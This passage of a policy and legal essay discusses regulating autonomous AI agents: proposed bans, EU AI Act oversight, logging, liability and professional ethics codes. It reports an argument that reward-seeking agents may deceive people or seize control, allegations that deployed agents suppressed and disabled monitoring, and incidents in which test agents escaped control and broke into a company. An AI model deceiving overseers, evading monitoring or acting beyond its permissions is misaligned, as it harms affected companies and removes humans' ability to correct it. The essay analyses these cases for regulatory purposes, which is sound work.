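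This informal system lacks most of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable for companies. The British Act has a published test, listed grounds for withdrawal, a public register and rights of appeal. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the US export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most rules on judicial review. According to an earlier Lawfare article, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is unclear whether the controls apply only to the model's weights or also to the dangerous content it can produce.

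The government was also concerned with the models' hacking ability and who could use them, not with how much they did without human involvement. A company could not have satisfied it by requiring a person to approve the models' actions. A pre-sale approval system meant to limit autonomy would need to examine the finished product and its permissions, which the model's developer may not control.

### Three proposals for a ban

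In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the more control people hand to an AI system, the more risk they face. They grade systems by how much the model decides, from those that only process text to those that can write and run their own code without human constraints. They oppose developing the last kind because, after considering values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit that would justify them. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people checked other sources before acting.

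Michael Cohen and colleagues make a narrower proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They would forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and would have regulators track the computing power and models needed to make them. These agents choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for success. A sufficiently capable agent that tries to maximise its reward over years has a reason to stop people from interfering with that reward, and deceiving them or taking control may be the most effective way to do so.

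The broadest proposal is a bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

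A bill floated by Bernie Sanders would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who tried would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The full text was not public when the sponsors announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

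All three proposals apply to development, so they would bind even a company that never sold anything. Representative Ro Khanna's plan on self-improving AI would also regulate development. These proposals would affect which products can be sold, because a company could not sell a system it was barred from building.

### Whether the definitions are clear enough

The Sanders–Casar definition is the vaguest and carries the heaviest penalties. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. General-purpose models already on sale outperform most adults at mathematics, programming and translation, so under the first reading the agency might have to destroy products that millions of people use. Under the second, a developer could claim an exemption because its model is worse than the best specialists in one field, such as novel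 writing.

The sponsors can reply that the new agency, advised by a board of experts, would work out the details, as happens under many technical laws. But American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, so Congress would need to set the main threshold itself before making violations punishable by 20 years in prison.

Cohen and colleagues offer a clearer test because it depends on how the developer built the agent. A company knows what it trained a system to maximise, and an inspector can read the training code. It is harder to decide how long a plan must be to count as "long-term". Developers now train coding agents on jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. With a threshold of one day, the ban could cover some of the most widely used agents on the market, but with a threshold of one year it may cover none of them.

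The line that Mitchell and her coauthors drew in 2025 between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems has a different weakness. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, and its user can switch off the permission checks, so the same system might be fully autonomous under one setting and not under another. This matters less in a paper that aims to persuade developers than it would in a statute. The paper advises developers to build semi-autonomous systems that people can still control.

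### Acting without proof of harm

Critics of a ban can fairly object that nobody can show the forbidden system is dangerous, because nobody has built one yet. Cohen and colleagues reply that it may be impossible to test a highly capable agent both safely and informatively. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, but without one the agent may recognise the test and behave well until a real opportunity arises.

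The July 2026 break-in partly supports this argument. OpenAI's test was useful because it revealed dangerous behaviour, but it did so by harming a company that had not agreed to take part. The models, however, were pursuing a narrow goal over days, not trying to secure a reward over years. Whether reinforcement learning produces agents that care about their reward over such long periods is still disputed, and the case for this ban depends heavily on whether it does.

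Drug companies and builders of nuclear reactors already have to prove safety in advance, and makers of self-driving cars in Britain will have to as well. All of them can win approval by providing that proof. The Sanders–Casar pause would give developers of advanced AI short of superintelligence a way to win approval once the agency had its rules in place, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent. A permanent ban makes sense only if no future evidence could make such a system acceptable, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can make one safe today.

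### Whether the work would move abroad

Companies cannot easily escape a ban on sales by operating from abroad, because it applies to foreign sellers too. If a country forbids the sale of agents that make payments without an authorised feature, a provider in Singapore must follow the rule to sell there, though some customers will find ways to use its product anyway. A ban on development is weaker, since researchers can move and foreign laboratories can continue the work.

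Sanders and Casar propose international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The UN vehicle rules show that the United States, China and Europe can still agree on technical safety. But those rules open a market for carmakers, while a ban on superintelligence would require each country to give up a possible military and economic advantage and trust that the others had done the same. Unlike the vehicle rules, a ban would also require inspections of data centres.

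Export controls can also drive customers away. An industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Sudden and unexplained orders cause this problem more than controls in general do. A ban with a clear definition and several months' notice would be easier for customers to plan around.

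### What a ban would cost

Mitchell and her coauthors think little would be lost, because semi-autonomous agents can provide most of the benefits. This is plausible for an AI travel agent that asks before it spends €600, but less so for driving. A car that needs constant supervision is no use to someone who cannot drive, and the Waymo figures suggest that removing the driver can prevent injuries. A general ban on fully autonomous systems would need to exempt cars that regulators have approved.

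The harm from the Sanders–Casar bill is harder to estimate. A pause on all advanced development would delay useful work in medicine and science as well as dangerous work, and it would last until a new federal agency had hired its staff and written its rules, which could take years. Supporters can answer that the delayed benefits would still be available later, whereas a loss of human control might be permanent. That is a good answer if the chance of such a loss is substantial, although the benefits would come too late for patients who died during the pause.

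Most of these drawbacks depend on how long the ban lasts and whether evidence can lift it. A legislature could copy the British approach to driverless cars, which makes the activity a crime by default but allows exceptions. The law could forbid developing long-term planning agents above a set capability until an independent body accepted a safety case. If Cohen and colleagues are right that nobody can currently test such agents safely, no developer would qualify, and the law would work as a ban until someone found a safe way to test them.

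## Checking compliance and assigning responsibility

Few AI products need an authority's approval before sale, so enforcing most limits on autonomy depends on what authorities can find out afterwards. Suppose the provider of a recruitment agent specifies that a recruiter must confirm each rejection email before the agent sends it. An employer starts using the agent in early 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. An inspector checking whether recruiters really confirm the emails can look for evidence at several stages, but the evidence at each stage will be incomplete.

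### Documents and tests before sale

The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. If it is, the provider tests the system, writes technical documentation, carries out the conformity assessment and signs a declaration that the system complies. The provider of a recruitment agent does all of this itself. Of the eight listed areas, only biometrics can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's July 2026 amendments.

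An inspector can demand the documentation and datasets, and in some circumstances the source code. She would learn that the agent has a confirmation screen and how it performed in the provider's tests, but not how any particular employer has set it up. She will seldom have reason to ask for this material until something has gone wrong.

Self-assessment leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not settle on a risk category under the Act for nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The experts were working from a draft of the law, so the share may be lower now. The standard on accuracy also gives metrics and methods but does not set a minimum accuracy for sale. An agent that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants could therefore meet the same standard as one that wrongly rejects 2%.

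For decades, the EU has let manufacturers assess most toys themselves. This works tolerably well because an authority can buy a toy in a shop and test it. Inspectors can also test AI products, but the provider may replace the underlying model a week later.

### What developers publish

Customers have much less information about an AI system than an inspector could obtain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 products for business workflows. For 25 of the 30, it found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only 4 had any published safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

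These counts cover only what companies publish, so some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. The sample covers well-known products as they stood at the end of 2025, and lesser-known developers may publish even less. Still, the index is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, because an employer choosing between two AI recruitment agents cannot compare safety results that neither provider has released.

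### Registration in the EU

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) notes that this duty also covers systems in the listed areas that the provider has judged exempt. Inspectors can therefore look for providers that exempt their systems too readily.

She can learn from the database that the recruitment agent exists and who sells it. Private employers do not have to register their use of it, so she cannot look up which of them to visit. Blycha and colleagues add that the entry does not constrain what the system does in operation, and that most agents probably fall outside the listed areas. The travel agent, for example, would not be in the database.

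### The FTC registry and private certifiers

The U.S. Senate's June draft of the AI AGENT Act would create a broader register. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agent used the access that large platforms must offer. Even someone who runs an agent only for herself would count as a provider. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised private certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not seem to require the agent to wait for the result, so an agent that does not meet the terms could have access to people's accounts for six months.

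Certifiers would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the draft and periodically assess whether agents meet them. A certified provider would have a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would have to show that the agent broke the rules despite its certificate. The FTC could deregister a provider for violations, and platforms could refuse access to agents from unregistered providers.

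The draft forbids the FTC to recognise a certifier that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. This is too weak, because a certifier could earn 20% of its revenue from each of five providers, all of which would prefer an easy assessment. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the issuers of the securities paid for the ratings. The FTC could reduce the problem by assigning certifiers to providers instead of letting providers choose.

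The FTC would see registrations, certificates, complaints and platforms' reports of agents they had turned away, but it would not automatically see what agents did. The draft gives the records of an agent's actions to the user, who can also tell the agent to delete them. The FTC would have to use its ordinary investigative powers to get any copies the provider still had.

### Identifying the person behind an agent

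A register is more useful if a shop can check it during a transaction. The agent would present a digital credential, and the shop would confirm that the credential was genuine and that a person or company was responsible for the agent. Legislators could require agents to be registered before they transact, just as cars must be registered before they use public roads. Blycha and colleagues favour this requirement because it would exclude agents whose owner is dead, dissolved or anonymous.

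They are promoting their own system, which would also check each act against a machine-readable record of the agent's authority before the act went ahead. A plain identifier is much simpler. With one, a shop would know whom to sue over a bad order, but not whether the agent's owner had approved it.

The main difficulty is that an agent using its owner's password in an ordinary browser can look just like its owner. A dishonest agent has no reason to present a credential, and a shop that wants the sale has little reason to insist on one. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on how many agents are registered. Identifiers could also help shops track customers, so each shop should receive a different code for the same agent, and only the registry should be able to link the codes.

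Registration is of little use if the registered party is a shell company with no money. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes three tiers of registration, the highest of which requires the deployer to post a bond. A bond seems sensible for agents that can spend large sums, but it would be excessive for those that do minor tasks such as renewing library books.

### Autonomy certificates

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents", which grades agents by the user's role, from operator to observer, also proposes an autonomy certificate. This digital document would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. A government agency, nonprofit or company would test the agent privately and issue the certificate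 if the evidence held up. The certificate would be included in the agent's metadata, so other developers and agents could read it.

For the recruitment agent, an inspector could compare the certified level with the employer's settings, which is much quicker than assessing the agent from scratch. A certificate at level 4, where the user is an approver, would still need to specify which step the user must confirm, because the agent might ask for a missing password but send rejections without approval.

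A new tool, model or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. The proposal allows faster renewal after minor changes, but it is hard to know which changes are minor. Providers could run a fixed set of tests after every update and send the certifier the results. A full review would be needed only if the agent skipped a required approval or its performance changed sharply.

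### Logs while the system is in use

Logs are the best evidence of whether recruiters confirm the rejection emails. The inspector could see that someone confirmed 400 rejections in 20 minutes, or three seconds each, but no log could show whether a slower recruiter was reading the applications.

An employer under investigation might edit its records, but a tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 501's hash. An employer that controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the software should send the latest one to an outside party every hour. That party can then detect a rewritten log without seeing any applicant's data.

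A log does not help if the software never records the event. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by OpenAI that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The log should therefore come from software the agent cannot control, such as the email system that sends the rejections. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, which is short for recruitment because a pattern of discrimination may take a year to become apparent.

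### Incident reports

A provider must report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by an AI recruitment agent could qualify. But a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection email, and nobody will report the discrimination if neither she nor the employer notices the pattern.

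The provider must also establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this is difficult when the system is an agent, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, an outside tool and the deployer's settings, and several companies may hold the evidence. The provider has to investigate after an incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty on providers of high-risk systems to send the results to the authority, though a legislature could easily add one.

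A California lawsuit illustrates how much companies can leave out when they choose what to disclose. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Companies may have fewer reporting duties during testing than they do for products.

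### Which European authority investigates

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had sole responsibility for supervising systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records. The same applies to systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

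For recruitment agents outside such platforms, the division is as follows.

| Who developed the agent and its model | Authority over the agent's provider | Authority over the employer using it |
|---|---|---|
| One company developed both and sells the agent | AI Office | National authority |
| The agent's provider licensed another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| The employer developed both for its own use | AI Office | AI Office |

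National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions, including systems connected with products such as medical devices and those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. For now, the AI Office's new role mostly concerns prohibited practices and transparency. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes responsibility for these areas as shared between the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

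Giving the AI Office responsibility for these systems makes sense, because it can examine the model and the product together instead of leaving up to 27 national authorities to ask the same company the same questions. But if an employer has switched off the confirmation step on an agent from the model's developer, the national authority can inspect only the employer and has to ask the AI Office to look into the provider. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

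Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, whose work ranged from robotics to law. METR, which concentrates on a narrow set of risks from advanced models, had 30. The AI Office's senior technical roles paid $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. The July amendments call for adequate resources and let the AI Office recover enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules, but only after the enforcement work has been done.

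### Investigation, correction and fines

The AI Office can ask a provider for information in two ways. The provider may ignore a "simple request", but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. A formal decision compels an answer, and the provider can challenge it in the Court of Justice. Officials can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices, but only in the EU. If all the provider's engineers are in San Francisco, the AI Office has to rely on requests and the threat of removing the product from the European market.

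A company may disclose little even under subpoena. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

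Once an authority finds a breach, it can order a correction, such as making the confirmation step impossible to switch off. It can also withdraw or recall the agent. For an online service, a recall in practice means cutting off access, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can ask other companies to block the connections customers use. These measures don't help people the agent has already rejected, so an order should also require the employer to review their applications again if the jobs are still open.

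A company that breaches the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority but cannot sue under the Act itself. She may still have a claim under other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could instead count a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. The state is also asking for court orders and the surrender of profits, which are much more likely to change what the company does.

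### The proposed federal override

California brought this case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It also has a statute specifically on developers of advanced AI, as does New York. The White House wants Congress to override such laws. In its legislative framework of March 2026, it argued that states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. It also argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects national security.

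A single federal standard would spare companies from meeting several sets of testing rules for one model. But Congress might remove the state rules without passing an adequate replacement. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act is much narrower because it would override state law only where the two are inconsistent.

An override limited to development would probably not affect SB 947, because that bill tells employers how to use software when they dismiss people. But the override might or might not block a state law requiring shopping agents to have spending limits, because the seller would call it a rule about developing the agent and the state would call it a consumer protection rule about the product. Congress could avoid years of litigation by expressly preserving state laws on the sale and use of AI products. It should also specify whether states may still apply general laws to a developer's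 testing, as California is now trying to do.

### Fault and strict liability

Regulatory enforcement does not by itself compensate people who are harmed. Under fault liability, an injured person must prove that a defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. This is hard when several companies and the user each controlled part of what happened, a difficulty that Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". They point out that companies supplying an agent's tools may fall outside the AI Act's main categories.

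Fault rules can also reward a lack of control. Noam Kolt notes that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs under agency law depends on how much control the principal has, so a company might escape liability by supervising its agent less. He proposes dividing liability according to who could best have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Courts may be moving in this direction. In 2024 a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens candidates, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

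Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, gives companies a reason to take precautions that a court might not think to require, but it can also make a careful company pay for someone else's mistake. The case for imposing it is strongest for providers, because they can fix a fault for every customer at once, and weaker for users who followed the instructions.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

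The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on a device or online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

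A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls. The maker of a defective component, which could include an AI model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the victim can recover full damages from either. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can also become liable as a manufacturer.

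The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except for property and data used only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The traveller with a useless ticket, the illustrator with too much toner and the rejected job applicant would therefore get nothing under it. This is a serious gap for agents, since many of the things they do wrong make people lose money or opportunities without injuring anyone. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

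### Insurance

Liability does little for a victim if the company cannot pay. Compulsory insurance solves this problem for cars. An insurer of AI systems could also require safeguards that a regulator has not thought of, and it might charge less to cover an agent with a fixed confirmation step and reliable logs.

AI is harder to insure than driving, partly because many customers depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 employers each have a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim in a year. The expected total is €1 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will probably pay close to that. But if one faulty model update would cause all the claims, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying €100 million. Some insurers are avoiding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

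Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Legislators could start by requiring insurance for agents that move large sums or can injure people, and cap the amount each policy must pay. A cap would leave some victims of a very large failure without full compensation, so a state fund might have to cover the rest.

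### One missing approval and one model update

Suppose the employer switches off confirmation of rejection emails on 1 March 2028 to clear a backlog. On 1 May the model's developer releases an update, and the agent's provider adopts it without testing. The agent begins to reject most people who have taken a career break.

Over the next two months, 300 such people apply. The old model would have rejected 40% of them, or 120, but the new one rejects 90%, or 270, so the update causes 150 extra rejections. If recruiters would have reversed half of these, 75 people lost their chance only because the update coincided with the missing confirmation. The other 75 would have been rejected even if recruiters had reviewed the decisions.

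The employer probably broke its duty to follow the provider's instructions. It may also have breached Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody reviewed the rejections. If most people with career breaks are women, the employer could be liable for indirect discrimination, and it cannot defend itself by blaming the software it chose.

The provider is also at fault. It relied on confirmation as a safeguard but let the employer turn it off, and it should have tested the update on past applications. The model's developer has less responsibility if it announced the change accurately, because it may not have known that anyone was using the model for recruitment. It has more if it changed the model without warning or concealed a problem its own tests had found.

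Under the AI Act, the provider needs a new conformity assessment if the update is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues discuss how hard it is to distinguish such a modification from a change in behaviour that the provider expected. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The provider could have avoided much of the difficulty by stating in its original assessment which updates it would accept and how it would test them. The employer used a switch the provider had supplied, which probably does not count as modifying the system. If the employer had rewritten the software to get round the confirmation screen, it might have become a provider itself.

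The date of sale could change the result. A high-risk system of a type already lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. If this agent first went on sale in November 2027, the employer may not have broken any AI Act oversight duty in March. The May update might then have brought the system under the rules.

An inspector can separate the two causes only if the logs record the model version and the approval setting for every rejection. She could then compare March and April, when the old model ran without confirmation, with the two months after the update. If the logs contain only the emails, each company can plausibly blame the other.

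The victims would be in a stronger position if the product were an insulin pump. Suppose a hospital switches off the requirement that a doctor approve each dose, and a later update causes overdoses. An injured patient could claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the pump was defective, its manufacturer would owe her full compensation even though the hospital's decision contributed to the harm. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the model's developer.

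## Professional codes of ethics and the law

Companies pay most of the fines and damages for a faulty AI recruitment agent, but individual engineers gave the employer the setting it used to turn off the agent's confirmation screen. Professional codes of ethics apply to such engineers. However, a software developer can usually break one without legal consequences, while a doctor who breaks her profession's code can lose her career.

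### What the ACM and IEEE codes ask of developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publish the best-known codes of ethics in computing. Neither code limits how much a system may do without a person. The ACM code (2018) mentions autonomy only as a right of individuals.

Several duties in the ACM Code of Ethics bear on AI agents. Members should avoid harm, including unjustified damage to property, and should undo or mitigate any harm they cause unintentionally. They should evaluate systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently while it is in use or not deploy it. This last duty is well suited to agents whose underlying model changes every few weeks.

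Members must also report signs of risk. According to the code, they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though misguided reports can do harm too. They may disclose confidential information if it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, but only to the appropriate authorities. A developer's ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on a task. A developer who decides to break a rule must accept responsibility for doing so.

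The IEEE code is much shorter. Members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to disclose dangers promptly, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's.

These duties are deliberately general. The ACM describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and two conscientious engineers could read it and disagree about whether an AI travel agent must get the user's approval before it pays.

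### What the bodies can do to a member

Under ACM's enforcement procedures in 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee decided whether to pursue it. Sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. If a case reached ACM's full council, three-quarters of all council members had to agree on a sanction. ACM could also decline a complaint about a matter that was already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation, which would probably include most serious incidents involving AI agents. ACM now has a separate committee for appeals. IEEE's bylaws (2022) also provide for censure, suspension and expulsion.

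A publication ban could seriously damage an academic's career, but an engineer who builds shopping agents can lose her ACM membership and keep her job. Her employer may never find out, because ACM keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, some people want ACM to be more open about the violations it finds.

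ACM may influence autonomy limits more by advising legislators. In its brief on autonomous agents, it calls for standards on delegation, audit trails and consumer disclosures, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

### Why codes have more force in medicine and civil engineering

In the United States, a doctor needs a state licence. A medical board can revoke it if she seriously breaches professional standards, and continuing to practise without it is a crime. Civil engineers who approve plans for public structures also need a licence. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the structural design, although no court had convicted them of a crime.

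Malpractice law gives a code force in a second way. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, explains how in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM. Most people accused of injuring someone through carelessness are judged by a standard of reasonable care, and a jury may decide that a whole industry's usual practice falls short of it. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not fitting them with working radios, even though most tugs had none. Doctors and lawyers are instead judged by a standard of customary care, under which the jury may ask only whether they followed practices that others in their field accept.

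A code of ethics can help define a doctor's legal duties if it reflects what doctors actually do. Codes carry little weight in most other occupations, because a jury can find conduct unreasonable even if a code allowed it. Civil engineering falls between the two. Courts have sometimes held engineers to ordinary reasonable care, so their codes depend more on licensing than on malpractice law for their force.

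### Why software is different

Most software developers need no licence. American licensing boards introduced a professional engineering exam in software in 2013, but only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the boards discontinued it after April 2019. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the designer of a car's brakes may not need a licence either. A licensing law for AI developers would treat them more strictly than most people who design products.

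Courts have also declined to treat developers as professionals. The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital*, from 1992. The judge listed features of a profession that software development lacked, including a licence, a system of discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility ahead of financial reward. Choi wrote in 2021 that every court to consider the question had refused to recognise software developers as professionals. Tobey argued in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that this could change as AI takes over work from people who are already subject to malpractice law. People injured by bad software can still sue for ordinary negligence, though they will usually sue the company rather than the individual developer.

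Choi thinks the judge's list is a poor test, because early sociologists drew up similar lists by describing occupations that already had high status. He also argues that legal recognition would make computing bodies' codes matter, and he thinks these bodies are mistaken to hope that a stronger code will win them that recognition.

### Whether AI developers should meet a professional standard

Choi would apply the customary care standard to an occupation that meets three conditions. Its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are inevitable even when they do competent work, and society cannot do without the service. Surgery meets all three conditions, but electrical work does not, because electricians largely agree on how to wire a house safely.

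Choi believes that ordinary software developers meet the conditions, but in *AI Malpractice* (2024) finds the case less clear for people who train AI models. A conventional programmer designs every path through the code, whereas a model's developer chooses the data, the learning method and some settings, and training determines the rest. Many of these choices rest on trial and error, so judgement still matters, but the developer makes fewer of them than a conventional programmer does, and experts may come to agree on how to make them. Harm is clearly common enough to meet the second condition.

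His conclusion is based on the third condition. In 2024 he thought AI services were not yet essential, and he compared them with aviation in the 1930s, when American law treated flying as exceptionally dangerous and imposed strict liability for crashes. He therefore prefers strict liability for AI in the short term. Courts could later move to customary care where experts still disagree, or to reasonable care where experts have agreed on basic standards. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, also favors strict liability in the short term.

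AI has spread widely since Choi wrote, but a widely used service is not necessarily essential. Most travellers could still book their own flights if the travel agent disappeared. A rural clinic that relies on an AI system to see patients would have a stronger case that the service is essential. Choi's distinction between software and AI also works less well for agents, because the decision to let an agent pay without asking concerns its permissions and the code around the model, which is closer to ordinary software design than to training.

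Professional status could even weaken limits on autonomy. Suppose nine out of ten travel companies stop asking customers to confirm payments. A jury applying a reasonable care standard could find all nine careless, but under a customary care standard an engineer could defend herself by showing that she did what her peers do. Choi accepts that a profession's expectations may be lower than a jury's in some respects and higher in others. He also asks whether a field should govern itself when many of its leading figures say that self-governance cannot work.

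Injured people would see some gains, since a professional cannot use a contract to escape malpractice claims. But in many states a member of the profession must first certify that the claim has merit, and that certification could be hard to get in a small field where most experts work for a few companies.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code could still be useful without legal force if it changed what developers do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers showed about half of them, chosen at random, a short version of the ACM code with a link to the full text, and told them it was the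 backbone of the company's culture. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. For each one, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

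One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). In another dilemma, 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay late instead of copying the company's source code to a personal drive.

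The study is too small to rule out a modest effect, since it would reliably detect only a change of about 27 percentage points or more on a single dilemma. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general statement like that. Participants only reported what they would do, and they faced no manager or deadline. Real pressure might make a code less effective, or make people more likely to look for one to cite.

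Several earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect. This study is often cited, but there does not seem to be a published replication with software developers. Many developers may also not know that the ACM code exists, since only 51 of the 105 professionals in the study were familiar with ACM, and 39 of those knew that it had a code.

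The researchers found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, while some of the others would. This does not prove that hearing about the scandal changed their minds, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, it would be worth testing whether teaching real cases works better than handing out principles.

### An instruction to remove an approval step

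Suppose an engineer works for the company that sells the travel agent. Her manager tells her to remove payment confirmation for all customers because too many of them abandon their bookings at that screen. The agent makes 50,000 bookings a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Customers catch half of these errors when they have to confirm payment. Without confirmation, 250 more wrong bookings would go through each month, and at €200 each, customers would lose another €50,000.

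The AI Act does not require the confirmation screen. The ACM code arguably does, since the company can foresee the harm and already has a way to reduce it. But her manager can cite the same code to justify replacing the screen with a spending cap and a ten-minute free cancellation period, which might protect customers better than a screen they click through without reading. The code gives her a strong reason to object to removing the safeguard without a substitute, but a weaker reason to insist on this screen.

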